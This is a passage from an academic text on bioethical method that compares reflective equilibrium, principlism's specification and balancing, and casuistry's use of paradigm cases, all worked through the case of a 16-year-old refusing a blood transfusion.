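Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, raised the more relevant objection that if people's moral intuitions are themselves products of heuristics, philosophers should not test moral theories by whether they fit those intuitions. DeGrazia and Millum describe some experimental support for this worry. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that people judged the same scenarios differently depending on the order in which they read them. DeGrazia and Millum reply that such findings are a good reason to discard the affected intuitions, but that the belief that order is morally irrelevant is itself a considered judgment. Experiments can therefore correct people's judgments only with the help of other judgments. This is a good defence of reflective equilibrium as a way of thinking, but a weaker one of its use as a standard for heuristics, since a shortcut will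 look accurate if people used the same shortcut to reach the judgments it is tested against.

Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, challenges the requirement that theory and intuition be consistent. Act utilitarianism implies that it would occasionally be right to punish an innocent person. Most people are sure that it never is, and this conflict normally counts against the theory. But utilitarianism also implies that this conviction is good to have. If people lost it, everyone would live in fear of becoming the next victim, and officials would often punish innocent people, mistakenly believing it was for the best. Eggleston suggests that a theory can be in harmony with an intuition either by implying that the intuition is true or by implying that it is good to have. He offers this as a revision of reflective equilibrium, not a replacement, and adds that a person still needs independent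 reasons for accepting the theory.

Eggleston's practical equilibrium would be an awkward standard for a method to match, even if he is right about when it is reasonable to accept a moral theory. If a judge could prevent a deadly riot by convicting an innocent man, a utilitarian in practical equilibrium could hold both that the conviction would be right and that it is good to believe it would be wrong. Eggleston lets each person decide which belief should govern her actions, so there is no single verdict for a method to match until she decides. The ordinary requirement of consistency is more useful for testing methods because it forces her to settle the conflict. Still, the utilitarian's approval of a belief she thinks is sometimes false is much like anyone's approval of a good heuristic.

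### Shortcuts, principles and moral error

All of these standards assume that we can tell when a shortcut has gone wrong. Fried pointed out in *Moral heuristics and the means/end distinction* that this is easy only when the aim is clear. If people are estimating how many words on a page have "n" as their second-to-last letter, they want the correct number, and anyone can check it by counting. If someone holds that a company should never knowingly make a product that will kill ten people, their aim is much less clear. The rule might be a shortcut for saving lives, or the person might accept it for its own sake.

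Fried's best example is a small child who has fallen down a well. The public will spend millions on the rescue, but would refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save 100 lives. If the only aim is to save lives, this is a mistake. But people may also think it inhuman to stand by while a particular child dies, in which case they are torn between two things they care about.

Sunstein identified a real principle by asking whether, on reflection, it coheres with everything else the person believes. Fried objected that this favours theories that measure all values on one scale, because those cohere most easily. One reply is that theories of rights and duties can also be coherent, as Rawls's is. Under Fried's own, less strict test, a conviction counts as a principle if a person still holds it as an end in itself after examining it hard alongside her other principles.

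The same question arises about respect for autonomy. A committee might defer to patients because they usually know what is good for them. In that case, deferring to the girl is an error if she is mistaken about her own good. But if the committee thinks that people have a right to control their own bodies, deferring to her may be right even if she is mistaken. To apply Fried's test, the members can ask whether they would still hesitate to transfuse a 40-year-old against her will if they were certain it would be better for her. If they would, they value autonomy as more than a shortcut to what is good for the patient.

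A more sweeping objection is that nobody can identify moral errors without first knowing the moral truth. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, complained that Sunstein had a theory of people's mistakes but no theory of the competence they were failing to exercise, like someone who lists slips of grammar without describing the grammar. Adler (2005) agreed that Sunstein relied on a disputed view about the nature of morality, but didn't think it mattered much, since one can identify mistakes within a theory. For instance, anyone who gives serious weight to consequences can call some popular judgments mistaken.

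In *Subjective Moral Biases & Fallacies*, Herman (2019) asks what standard of moral error a scientist could use. Psychologists can safely call it an error to think that Linda, a character in a famous experiment, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because science itself depends on the laws of probability. They can also call it an error to overestimate the distance to a mountain in haze, because they can measure it. But Herman doubts that any scientific journal would let them call people wrong for violating Kant's categorical imperative.

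Herman proposes measuring people's judgments against an idealized form of their own morality. A judge who is sincerely committed to racial equality but unknowingly gives black defendants longer sentences is making a mistake by his own standards. Psychologists can identify the mistake without claiming to know the moral truth. Herman thinks the mistake would also be easier to correct this way, since people accept the authority of their own moral views and may not accept anyone else's.

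This answers the objection, but it means that a committed racist who discriminates on purpose makes no error of this kind. Herman accepts that such a person may have the wrong morality, and isn't claiming that whatever people believe is right for them. A hospital that adopted this standard would also need a different target for each doctor. A method that led to respecting the girl's refusal might be accurate for a doctor who puts autonomy first and inaccurate for a colleague who puts survival first.

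### When good judges disagree

Those two doctors might still disagree even if both knew every fact and had no bias. Firth's list of qualities doesn't guarantee that two ideal observers would react alike, and DeGrazia and Millum expect that some patient and well-meaning people will never agree. The target would then be a range of verdicts rather than one.

A range can still rule out many options. Ideal judges might disagree about whether to override the girl's refusal but all agree that the doctors must not give her blood and tell her it is saline. Respecting her refusal and openly overriding it would then both be within the range, but a method that recommended the secret transfusion would be wrong.

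A tester has to decide how to score cases on which ideal judges would disagree. Suppose that, out of 100 yes-or-no cases, all ideal judges would agree on 60. On each of the other 40, 60% of the judges would give one answer and 40% would give the other.

- Rawls would leave out the 40, because he saw no reason to be confident in a judgment that competent people dispute. This makes the scores clear but ignores the cases where people most want help.
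- If the tester accepts any verdict within the range, every method gets all 40 right, and so does tossing a coin.
- If each verdict scores the proportion of ideal judges who share it, the best possible total is 60 + (40 × 0.6) = 84. A method that scored 80 would then be nearly perfect, although 80 out of 100 sounds mediocre.

The third way of scoring seems the most informative if the tester reports the maximum as well as the score. But real judges may disagree only because some are badly informed, so a tester should first check whether the disagreement shrinks as the judges learn more.

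### Answers that can stand in for the ideal

In practice, a tester needs a proxy for the ideal judgment. The usual choices are an ethics committee's verdict, a textbook solution, a survey result, and a person's own later judgment.

A committee is a natural choice because its members have time to discuss a case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg contrast this with a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. But they note that committees rarely have time to study all the information or hear everyone's view, that members may listen to some colleagues more than others, and that groupthink is a danger. The members' values may also differ from those of the public, who pay for public hospitals. Rawls's seventh condition suggests another problem. If the members use the four principles to reach their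 verdict, that verdict is a poor test of principlism, because a match may only mean that two groups have applied the same method in the same way. It would help to ask each member for a verdict before the discussion and without mentioning any framework, although this would not undo their training.

Textbook solutions are easy to obtain and are fixed in advance, so nobody can adjust them to favor a method. However, a textbook's author has already decided which facts to mention, which is often the hardest part of a real case, and may have chosen the case because it illustrates a principle neatly. The solutions also reflect the views of their time. In 1803, Thomas Percival approved of deceiving some gravely ill patients, and a student graded against his judgments would have been marked correct for agreeing.

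Surveys include people whom committees leave out, and researchers can vary the information and wording to see how the answers change. But participants may spend only a few minutes on the questions, have no responsibility for the outcome, and may answer differently on another day. Their values can also conflict with professional practice. Most kidney exchanges consider medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list. Many people surveyed by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team also wanted exchanges to consider how many dependents a patient has. A method that favoured patients with more dependents might therefore match a survey but conflict with a hospital's rules.

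A person's own later judgment is the closest of the four to Herman's standard. The surgeon could reconsider his decision a week later, after some sleep and with the patients' charts in front of him. This would correct for haste and tiredness, but not for a lifelong prejudice, and he might be reluctant to admit a mistake. He would also know what happened to the patient, which could make a reasonable gamble look foolish. It would be better to have him judge a similar case whose outcome he doesn't know.

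Errors in the proxy can make a method look either worse or better than it is. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases a method matches the ideal judgment 80 times and a committee matches it 90 times. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right in 72 cases and both to be wrong in 2, so they would agree in 74. If they are never wrong about the same case, they agree in only 70. But if the method is wrong in all 10 of the cases that the committee gets wrong, they agree in 90, and the method looks better than it is because it shares the committee's errors. So it is safer to use several proxies that are likely to err in different ways, such as a committee in another country, a survey of well-informed patients and the doctors' own later judgments, than to ask three committees with the same training.

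## Working a case by principles

A tester needs a verdict to compare with the chosen proxy, and reaching one through principlism takes six steps. Users describe the case, find the principles that bear on it, specify those principles, balance any that still conflict, check the result against Beauchamp and Childress's conditions for overriding a principle, and state the verdict and any moral loss it involves.

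Reichlin (2026), in *Etica dei principi?*, notes that the first three editions of Beauchamp and Childress's book had a diagram with arrows linking principles to rules and rules to judgments about particular acts, which made the method look like deduction. Beauchamp and Childress took up specification in the fourth edition, in 1994. The eighth edition, from 2019, became the final version when Beauchamp died in February 2025. Its readers still have to make their own choices at every step.

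### Describing the case and finding the principles

The doctors treating the girl who refuses blood could describe her as a minor refusing life-saving treatment, or as a thoughtful believer who would rather take a 40% risk of death than break God's law. Both descriptions are true, but each makes a different verdict seem obvious.

One option is to mention only what anybody could understand, whatever their beliefs. Bernard Gert, K. Danner Clouser and Charles Culver require this in their own method. *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni 2026) describes them as principlism's most influential critics. The doctors would then write that a transfusion would force on the girl something she abhors, without mentioning God. This keeps either side's beliefs from deciding the case at the outset. The other option is to write down everything that might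 matter. This takes longer, but the doctors are less likely to overlook, say, that she has been arguing with her parents about religion for a year. It seems best to write the long version first and then take out the loaded words. It also helps to give plain numbers, for example that 35 out of 100 patients like her would survive with blood but die without it.

Beneficence and respect for autonomy obviously bear on the case. So does non-maleficence, since a transfusion can cause a bad reaction and holding her down for it would be traumatic. It is less clear whether justice does. The doctors might include it because Jehovah's Witnesses should get the same care as everyone else, or leave it out because blood isn't scarce and nobody else's treatment depends on the decision.

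A list of four principles can also make people stop looking for other considerations once they have written something under each heading. Reichlin points out that W. D. Ross, whose theory of several independent duties was a model for principlism, also included duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude. If the surgeon promised the girl on admission that nobody would give her blood, that promise matters, but none of the four headings would lead the doctors to consider it.

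### Specifying the principles

Specification means narrowing a general principle by stating when, to whom and how it applies. The philosopher Henry Richardson introduced the idea in 1990, and David DeGrazia applied it to medical ethics in 1992 under the name "specified principlism". Furlan sets out Richardson's three requirements for the narrower norm. Anything that satisfies it must also satisfy the original norm, if we treat both as having no exceptions. It must add something substantive, such as who, when or by what means, and not merely make an exception. What it adds must be relevant to the original norm.

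The first requirement is easy to break without noticing. Beauchamp and Childress offered "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. (An advance directive records how a patient wants doctors to treat her if she can no longer decide.) But a patient may change her mind and then lose the ability to decide before updating the document. A doctor who followed it would obey the rule without respecting her autonomy. DeMarco and Ford (2006), in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, use this example to explain why Richardson thought the link between the principle and the rule needed a lot of argument.

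For a four-year-old, the doctors could use a specification of Beauchamp's that DeMarco and Ford also discuss. It requires doctors to respect parents' refusal of treatment unless the refusal amounts to abuse or neglect or violates a right of the child. Refusing blood that a small child needs counts as a form of neglect, so the doctors may transfuse. But the 16-year-old is refusing for herself, and the doctors could specify respect for autonomy in at least two ways:

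- Respect a refusal by any patient who understands its consequences.
- Respect a refusal by any adult who understands its consequences.

Both meet Richardson's requirements and remove the conflict, but in opposite ways. The first requires the doctors to accept her refusal, while the second leaves them no duty of autonomy to weigh against saving her life.

Beauchamp chooses between specifications by their coherence. A specification is acceptable if it makes the norms that people have kept after reflection support one another more strongly. The first version fits well with letting 16-year-olds consent to risky operations, but it would also apply to an articulate child of 11. The second protects teenagers from pressure at home, but it treats a patient the day before her eighteenth birthday the same way as a toddler. The doctors could compromise by respecting a younger patient's refusal only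 if she has held the conviction for years and repeats it when her parents are out of the room. That seems more plausible than either of the other versions, although it takes longer to apply and someone has to decide how many years are enough.

Whoever adds the word "adult" to the principle of autonomy has already decided that the girl's survival matters more than her refusal, even though the addition looks like a clarification. Furlan raises this as a general problem, because people who specify principles seem to need to decide first which principle has priority.

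### Balancing what still conflicts

If the doctors don't trust any of these specifications, they have to judge which principle weighs more in this case. They could rank the principles in advance. Ross thought the duty not to harm was generally stricter than the duty to help. Robert Veatch, another founder of bioethics, went further and put respect for autonomy, justice, keeping promises and not killing ahead of beneficence and non-maleficence, so that doctors would have to satisfy the first group before considering the second. Reichlin stresses that Beauchamp and Childress don't rank their principles, even roughly.

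A ranking of principles is quick to apply, and it would protect the girl from a doctor who simply finds her religion irritating. But under a strict order like Veatch's, even a slight infringement of autonomy would outweigh any benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Beauchamp and Childress doubt any ranking would hold up over time.

Braus (2024), in *Compassionate Principlism*, replaces beneficence with a principle of compassion, which requires people to reduce unnecessary suffering as much as possible, and uses it to settle conflicts among the other principles. This doesn't help much in the girl's case. A forced transfusion might cause her years of anguish, while dying unconscious might involve little suffering for her, though a great deal for her parents. Many people would also think her death a terrible loss even if nobody suffered from it.

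The alternative to ranking is to balance case by case. DeMarco and Ford distinguish intuitive balancing, in which people give no reasons for putting one value above another, from deliberative balancing, in which they do. In *The practice of balancing in clinical ethics case consultation*, McDougall, Shadbolt and Gillam (2019) found that their own work as clinical ethicists in Melbourne was more intuitive than they liked. They describe two composite cases of girls with cancer whose treatment threatened their fertility. Surgeons could remove and freeze some ovarian tissue, but nobody knew whether it would lead to a baby.

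Ellie, aged three, was going to have a general anaesthetic anyway, and her ovaries were probably healthy. Aiaysha, aged six, would have needed an extra operation, bled easily, and was frightened of surgery, and her ovaries might already have been damaged. The ethicists supported offering the procedure to Ellie but not to Aiaysha. Both recommendations seem sensible, but the ethicists couldn't say afterwards exactly how they had got from the list of benefits and burdens to their conclusion.

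They suggest four ways to do better. Members of a group can score each consideration out of ten, solely to find out where they disagree. The members can also "drill down" into the facts and into what a value such as fertility means to people. They can compare considerations in pairs, giving a reason for each comparison. And they can do all this with colleagues who will challenge them.

Suppose an ethics committee tries this for the girl. Everyone scores survival highly, but the scores for her refusal range from 4 to 9. The member who gave it a 4 explains that her parents were present every time she refused. Someone then talks to her alone, and she repeats her refusal in her own words.

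The committee then compares considerations in pairs. The medical risks of a transfusion are tiny compared with a 35-percentage-point increase in the girl's chance of survival, so the members set them aside. Weighing her survival against her refusal is harder. One member argues that she can reconsider her religion at 25 only if she lives. Another replies that a forced transfusion is certain to violate her deepest conviction but has only a 35% chance of saving her life. The committee narrowly decides to respect her refusal, though another careful committee might well decide the opposite.

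### Conditions for overriding a principle

Respecting the girl's refusal means overriding beneficence, and Beauchamp and Childress set conditions for overriding any principle. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, quotes five of them from the fourth edition, and later editions have a sixth. In plain words:

1. There are better reasons to act on the overriding principle than on the other one.
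2. The aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic chance of success.
3. There is no morally preferable alternative.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. The people responsible keep its bad effects to a minimum.
6. They treat everyone affected impartially.

Clarinval and Biller-Andorno (2014), in *Challenging Operations*, recommend these conditions to humanitarian aid workers, who have no set criteria for weighing principles either.

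The third condition could change the verdict. If an operation and a clotting drug would raise the girl's chance of survival without blood from 60% to 85%, a transfusion would add only 10 percentage points, and forcing one on her would be much harder to defend. The committee could apply the sixth condition by asking whether it would accept the same refusal from a girl who wasn't religious but had a horror of other people's blood.

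The third and fourth conditions overlap. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* argues that two similar conditions, in a public health framework that Childress helped write, are logically equivalent. Locking up tuberculosis patients until they finish their treatment isn't necessary if paying them to finish it would work, and for the same reason it isn't the least possible infringement. So a committee shouldn't treat meeting both conditions as two separate reasons for confidence in its verdict.

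Tomlinson's criticism is more serious. He argues that the first condition begs the question, because the committee is trying to find out which reasons are better. The other conditions can show that the conflict is real and unavoidable, but they don't help the committee decide which principle weighs more. He adds that Beauchamp and Childress often just announce the answer. In one of their cases, a doctor knows that a patient has HIV, but the patient doesn't want to hear his test result. Their justification for telling him is a single sentence that refers to the possible consequences. Tomlinson concludes that balancing is intuition without reasons.

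He seems right about the conditions but too pessimistic about balancing. The arguments that the girl could reconsider at 25, and that the violation is certain while the benefit isn't, are reasons to give a consideration more or less weight. They don't prove anything, and at some point there are no more reasons to give, but they could change the mind of someone who hadn't thought of them.

The last step is to state the verdict and what is lost by following it. The committee might write that it recommends respecting the girl's refusal, that this raises her risk of death from 5% to 40%, and that three of its seven members thought this increase too great. DeMarco and Ford think that admitting how close a decision was helps people who disagree to understand it. The loss can also create new duties. Beauchamp and Childress describe a doctor who breaks a promise to take her son to the library because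 a patient will die if she leaves. On Ross's view the promise still counts, so she should make it up to her son. Reichlin thinks that in Beauchamp and Childress the winning principle more or less cancels the losing one. Ross's view seems better here, because doctors who withhold blood surely owe the girl every other treatment she will accept.

### The same case as a weighted sum

One can also do the balancing with numbers, like the hospital with the spreadsheet, but with a weight for each principle. If transfusion gets a score from −1 to +1 under each principle, compared with withholding blood, the total is

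*S* = *w*_B × *b* + *w*_N × *n* + *w*_A × *a*

where *b*, *n* and *a* are the scores for beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, and the weights *w* add up to 1. A positive total favours transfusion. Suppose that transfusion scores +0.8 on beneficence, because it greatly improves her chance of survival, −0.2 on non-maleficence and −0.7 on autonomy. Justice is left out.

With equal weights, the total is (0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7) ÷ 3, or about −0.03, which is narrowly against transfusing. With weights of 0.5 for beneficence, 0.2 for non-maleficence and 0.3 for autonomy, the total is 0.40 − 0.04 − 0.21 = +0.15, which is in favour.

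The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the verdict depends on judgment. Changing the weights changed the verdict, and changing the scores can too. With equal weights, a committee that rated the loss of autonomy at −0.5, perhaps because it suspected parental pressure, would get +0.03 and transfuse. Even the +0.8 depends on a view of what is good for people. The girl may believe that accepting blood would deny her eternal life, and so not consider it a benefit at all. *Principlism's Balancing Act (2020)* argues that both specification and balancing need a theory of what is good and bad for human beings, and that principlism doesn't have one.

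Could easier cases tell us which weights are right? Suppose that the medical facts are the same for a child of 4 and a woman of 40, and only the autonomy score changes:

| Patient's age | Autonomy score | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.1 | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| 16 | −0.7 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| 40 | −1.0 | −0.13 | +0.06 |

Most doctors would transfuse the child and respect the woman's refusal. Equal weights give both answers, but the second set of weights favours transfusing the woman by force, which is a good reason to reject that set.

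This doesn't settle the girl's case. If we keep the weight for non-maleficence at 0.2 and divide the other 0.8 between beneficence and autonomy, we get the accepted answers for the child and the woman whenever the weight for beneficence is between about 0.13 and 0.47. The verdict for the girl changes at 0.40, which is within that range, so a committee could agree with nearly everyone about the easy cases and still go either way on hers.

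### Typical errors

Someone who works a case by principles can miss an important feature of it. Beauchamp and Childress endorsed a court's decision that Larry McAfee, a paralysed man in Georgia who depended on a ventilator, had a right to disconnect it and die. Tomlinson notes that McAfee dropped his demand after disability groups offered him real alternatives to living in hospitals and institutions. This doesn't show that the court was wrong about his rights, but anyone who weighed only his autonomy against the value of his life would have missed that he might have wanted a different place to live.

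Another error is to use the same weights in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes John McMillan's complaint that newcomers to bioethics sort an issue under the four principles and then let autonomy trump the rest. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, cite Søren Holm's related worry that Beauchamp and Childress's account of specification and balancing could give autonomy too much influence. Fixed weights are convenient for a program, and METHAD, an experimental adviser on clinical ethics, also turns the principles into numbers. But the weights people give the principles in the abstract don't seem to predict their choices in actual cases.

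A doctor can also easily count the same thing twice. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* puts preventing harm and weighing benefits against harms under beneficence, and not inflicting harm under non-maleficence. A doctor might therefore give transfusion +0.8 for saving the girl's life and then, reasoning that withholding blood would harm her, raise the non-maleficence score from −0.2 to +0.3. With equal weights, the total goes from −0.03 to +0.13, and the verdict changes because the doctor has counted the same possible death twice. Double counting can also weigh against transfusion, if the doctor counts her distress at a forced transfusion both as a harm and as part of the loss of autonomy. A committee can guard against this by listing the facts first and assigning each to one principle.

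### Whether the principles guide anyone

Clouser and Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 as a criticism. In later work with Culver, as Annoni explains, they argued that a genuine principle, such as Mill's principle of utility, summarizes a theory, so anyone unsure how to apply it can consult the theory. In their view, the four principles have no common theory behind them. They are more like chapter headings that remind people of topics to think about, and they help only when people already know what to do. In the girl's case, "autonomy" and "beneficence" name a conflict that everyone in the room had already noticed.

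Beauchamp and Childress reply that they are offering a practical framework, not a philosophical theory. More theory probably wouldn't settle the girl's case anyway. Gert, Clouser and Culver would have the doctors ask whether moral agents would favour everybody knowing that doctors may act this way in such circumstances. If all would, the act is strongly justified, and if none would, it is unjustified. If they disagree, the act is controversial, and a doctor could do it but might be liable to punishment. People would surely disagree about forcing blood transfusions on competent 16-year-olds, so this more systematic method doesn't give a definite verdict either.

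If principlism claims only to approximate ideal judgment, it doesn't need a theory behind it. A parent can use a thermometer to decide whether to keep a child home from school without understanding infections. But the critics are right that a list of topics isn't a complete method. There is no *M(c)* to compare with *J(c)* until a particular committee uses the list, and another committee might reach a different verdict. So it would make more sense to test how much the principles help. Researchers could give similar groups the same cases, with and without the principles, and see which verdicts are closer to the proxy. Even a checklist might do well on this test if people often forget relevant considerations.

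The critics also object that there is no impartial way to choose between specifications. Two people can follow the method properly, reach opposite conclusions, and each claim to be right. Such inconsistency limits a heuristic's accuracy. Suppose each of 100 cases has one correct answer, yes or no, and two committees agree on 70 of them. In the other 30, exactly one committee is right. Even if both are right whenever they agree, they average only 70 + 15 = 85 correct answers.

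### Specification or balancing

In 2000 Carson Strong, a defender of casuistry, objected that specification fails when applied to a detailed clinical case. His example was a newborn with trisomy 18, a severe genetic disorder. She had serious heart defects, her oesophagus didn't reach her stomach, and she had a 10% chance of surviving her first year. Her parents wanted neither surgery nor artificial feeding. Richardson had discussed a similar case in much less detail, and had specified a rule that doctors should respect parents' reasonable choices as long as these respect the child's rights. Strong objected that nobody could apply this rule without first deciding what the baby's rights were, since the parents' choice would violate a right to surgery if she had one, but might be reasonable if she didn't.

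*Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* defends specification by arguing that Strong's own method is very similar to it in structure and function, and that applied ethics needs some such method for deciding which facts matter. This is a fair reply to Strong, but it doesn't help anyone decide about the baby.

Strong's example matters less if specification is a heuristic, because a heuristic can be useful without settling every case. Beauchamp's rule about parents quickly gives a widely accepted answer for a four-year-old who needs blood, even though it gives none for the girl. The usefulness of specification depends on how many of a hospital's cases its rules cover, how often their answers are right, and whether the staff notice when a rule doesn't fit. We can't judge any of this from one trisomy 18 case, although the case does suggest that specification may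 help least in the situations where people most want help.

DeMarco and Ford prefer balancing to both specification and casuistry. They argue that a rulebook detailed enough to be useful would be too long to use, and that its rules would hide the values people weighed in writing them. A doctor who looks up "respect refusals by adults" can't tell from the rule what its writers thought about a mature 16-year-old, or how close the decision was. Balancing keeps the competing values in view and lets people adjust their judgment as the risks change.

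Richardson, by contrast, thought that balancing tends to mask people's real reasons and gives them an excuse to be lazy. He seems right about intuitive balancing, and DeMarco and Ford largely avoid this criticism by asking for reasons. But McDougall and colleagues admit that even their strategies can't rule out a group starting with a gut feeling and finding reasons for it afterwards.

For a heuristic, showing one's reasons is useful mainly because it helps others find mistakes. The effort a heuristic takes also matters. Suppose that a committee needs two hours to balance a case, while writing a good rule takes ten hours and applying it takes ten minutes. The rule first saves time at the sixth case, when balancing has taken 12 hours in total and the rule 11. So a hospital that often sees the same problem should probably balance once, carefully, and turn the result into a rule, with the reasons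 attached so that staff can tell when it doesn't apply. DeMarco and Ford could accept this, since they allow rules of thumb that show what people weighed.

DeMarco and Ford object that casuistry's comparisons add nothing to the reasons for a decision. Strong decided that the baby with trisomy 18 was more like a newborn with most of her brain missing, whom doctors may stop treating, than like one with a mild disorder, whom they should treat. His reasons were the baby's poor chance of survival and severe mental disability. DeMarco and Ford reply that those facts support stopping treatment without any comparison. But even if they do, people may weigh such facts more accurately when they can compare them with a settled case, just as it is easier to judge which of two boxes is heavier than to guess the weight of one.

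## Working a case by comparison with settled cases

Casuists start from paradigm cases, whose answers almost everyone accepts, and compare the doubtful case with them. The classical casuists never explained their method, so Jonsen and Toulmin inferred it from how those casuists handled cases. Jonsen later wrote down the steps, though Braunack-Mayer (2001), in *Casuistry as bioethical method*, notes that they vary between his papers. One workable order is to set out the circumstances, name the maxims, place the case among others of its kind, find the nearest paradigm cases, argue from the similarities and differences, and say how certain the verdict is.

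### Circumstances and maxims

Casuists describe a case by asking who did what, when, where, how and by what means. For hospital cases, Jonsen, the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade sorted the questions under four topics: the medical facts, the patient's preferences, her quality of life, and the context, such as her family and the cost of treatment. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* compares this to the "history and physical" that medical students learn to do for every patient. *Casuistry* (Tallmon, 2001) explains that each topic leads to further questions. Asking what a patient wants, for example, also means asking whether she understands the choice and whether anyone is pressuring her.

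For the girl who refuses blood, the first topic would cover her chances with and without a transfusion, and the second would cover her repeated refusals. Under quality of life, her doctors might note that she could recover fully after a transfusion but that she could also believe for years that she had disobeyed God. They would list her age and her parents' faith under context.

Casuists prefer long descriptions because a single detail can change which settled cases are relevant. In *Principles and Particularity*, Arras recalls the legal scholar Robert Burt's suggestion that a burn patient who refused treatment and asked to die might have wanted to know whether the people around him still cared about him. If the girl is partly asking whether her parents would still love her after a transfusion, her refusal is less like that of a 40-year-old with settled views.

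The next step is to name the maxims, short rules that identify what kind of moral problem the case is. Braunack-Mayer describes a maxim as a cut-down principle. Respect for autonomy, for example, might become "persons have a right to take their own risks". At least two maxims apply to the girl's case: patients who understand a risk may take it, and doctors should not let a child die for her parents' beliefs.

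According to *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* (Coughlin, 2006), the casuist then decides which maxim should "rule" the case. But doctors who chose a maxim at this point would settle the verdict before comparing the girl's case with any other. It seems better to keep both maxims until the comparison gives a reason to choose between them.

### Finding the paradigm cases

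In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen borrows terms from the natural sciences, calling the structure of a case its morphology and the arrangement of similar cases a taxonomy. His taxonomy for stopping life support begins with patients whose brains have died, because doctors have no duty to treat a dead body. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next, followed by patients with diminished mental capacity. Tallmon observes that people agree about the first cases in such a line and disagree more as the cases get further from the paradigm. Jonsen's third term, kinetics, describes how certainty passes from a paradigm to the cases near it, as one billiard ball sets another moving.

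Jonsen requires that a paradigm's circumstances be clear, its maxim unambiguous, and the rebuttals weak in the eyes of almost any observer. Paradigms are also usually public cases, so many people have had the chance to criticize the verdict. One of his examples is the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that doctors could disconnect her ventilator.

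Even a famous paradigm can be hard to apply. In 1985 the same court heard the case of Claire Conroy, who had severe dementia and depended on a feeding tube. Arras (2017), in *Methods in bioethics*, points out that the lesson of the Quinlan case depends on which of its features mattered. Both women had a bleak prognosis and a doubtful balance of benefits and burdens, so the cases were alike if those features mattered. The earlier case is much less help if the vegetative state and the ventilator mattered, because Conroy had neither.

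Arras also works through a case to a verdict. Robert Johnson, a premature baby, had spent ten months in intensive care and weighed 6.6 pounds. He had suffered strokes and seizures, needed a ventilator, and could not absorb food. The staff felt that they were torturing him, but his parents wanted them to do everything possible.

The taxonomy ran from ordinary cases, in which well-meaning parents decide for their child, to the case of a baby the same unit had seen several years earlier. She had a fatal genetic disorder, and her intestines were outside her body. Her parents had called surgery "God's will", but the whole team had agreed to refuse it as painful and futile. The team decided Robert was more like this baby, because in both cases treatment would cause great suffering without a compensating benefit.

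The comparison gave the staff a clearer idea of what "excessive burden" meant. But the earlier case was a weaker paradigm than Jonsen's definition requires. The definition calls for a verdict that almost any observer would accept, and here the agreement came from everyone on a single team. Some of the same people may also have judged both babies.

Two paradigms fit the girl's case better. In one, doctors respect a 40-year-old's refusal, and in the other, they treat a four-year-old despite her parents' objections. American courts have backed doctors in cases like the four-year-old's since at least 1952. The medical facts are again the same for all three patients, so the committee only has to consider how the patients differ.

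The girl is like the adult because she understands what might happen and is speaking for herself. She is like the child because she is a minor, lives with her parents and learned her religion from them. Listing similarities and differences is routine enough that a computer program, TRUTH-TELLER, has done it for dilemmas about honesty. Deciding how much each one matters is harder.

### Measuring the distance

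The committee can make the comparison explicit by scoring each patient from 0 to 1 on every relevant feature. Suppose it chooses understanding, independence of conviction (how far the patient's belief is her own), and legal adulthood. It gives the adult 1 and the child 0 on all three, and gives the girl 0.9 for understanding, 0.6 for independence and 0 for legal adulthood.

| Feature | Child | Girl | Adult | Girl's distance from child | Girl's distance from adult |
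|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Independence of conviction | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Legal majority | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distance between the girl *g* and a paradigm *p* is

*D*(*g*, *p*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*g*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i*. With every weight set at 1, she is exactly as far from the child as from the adult. If the committee doubles the weight of legal majority, her distance from the adult rises to 2.5 while her distance from the child stays at 1.5, so the nearest case favours treating her. If it drops legal majority altogether, the distances are 0.5 from the adult and 1.5 from the child, which favours respecting her refusal. So her likeness to either paradigm depends on which features the committee chose to count.

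The result also depends on the scores. If the committee lowered her independence of conviction from 0.6 to 0.5, she would be 1.4 from the child and 1.6 from the adult, so the result would favour transfusion. A single conversation with her could easily change the score by that much.

The committee can argue about the features, including why it should matter that she is under 18. One answer is that most people under 18 understand less and depend more on their parents. But the committee has already scored her on both, so on this answer it should drop the third feature, because counting her age too would penalize her twice. Another answer is that adults are responsible for keeping minors alive until they can make such choices with more experience. In that case legal majority matters in itself and should stay. Measuring distances won't resolve this moral disagreement, but the committee can see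 from the model that the verdict depends on it.

DeMarco and Ford's complaint that comparisons add nothing to the reasons for a decision is right about this very simple form of casuistry. With only two paradigms, coded 0 and 1, finding the nearest case amounts to taking a weighted average of the girl's scores and checking whether it is above one half. With equal weights, her average is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5, so her case is equally close to both paradigms. A committee could use the same sort of weighted sum with principles.

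They are less clearly right once there are more cases. Suppose the hospital once respected the refusal of a 17-year-old who scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The girl is only 0.3 away from him, and since both are minors, this stays true whatever weight legal majority has. The committee could follow his case without settling what it thinks about age. But his case was controversial, and if the members are only 70% sure that the hospital was right about him, comparing her with him can't make them more than 70% sure about her. They have to choose between his case, which is close but uncertain, and a more distant one that they are certain about.

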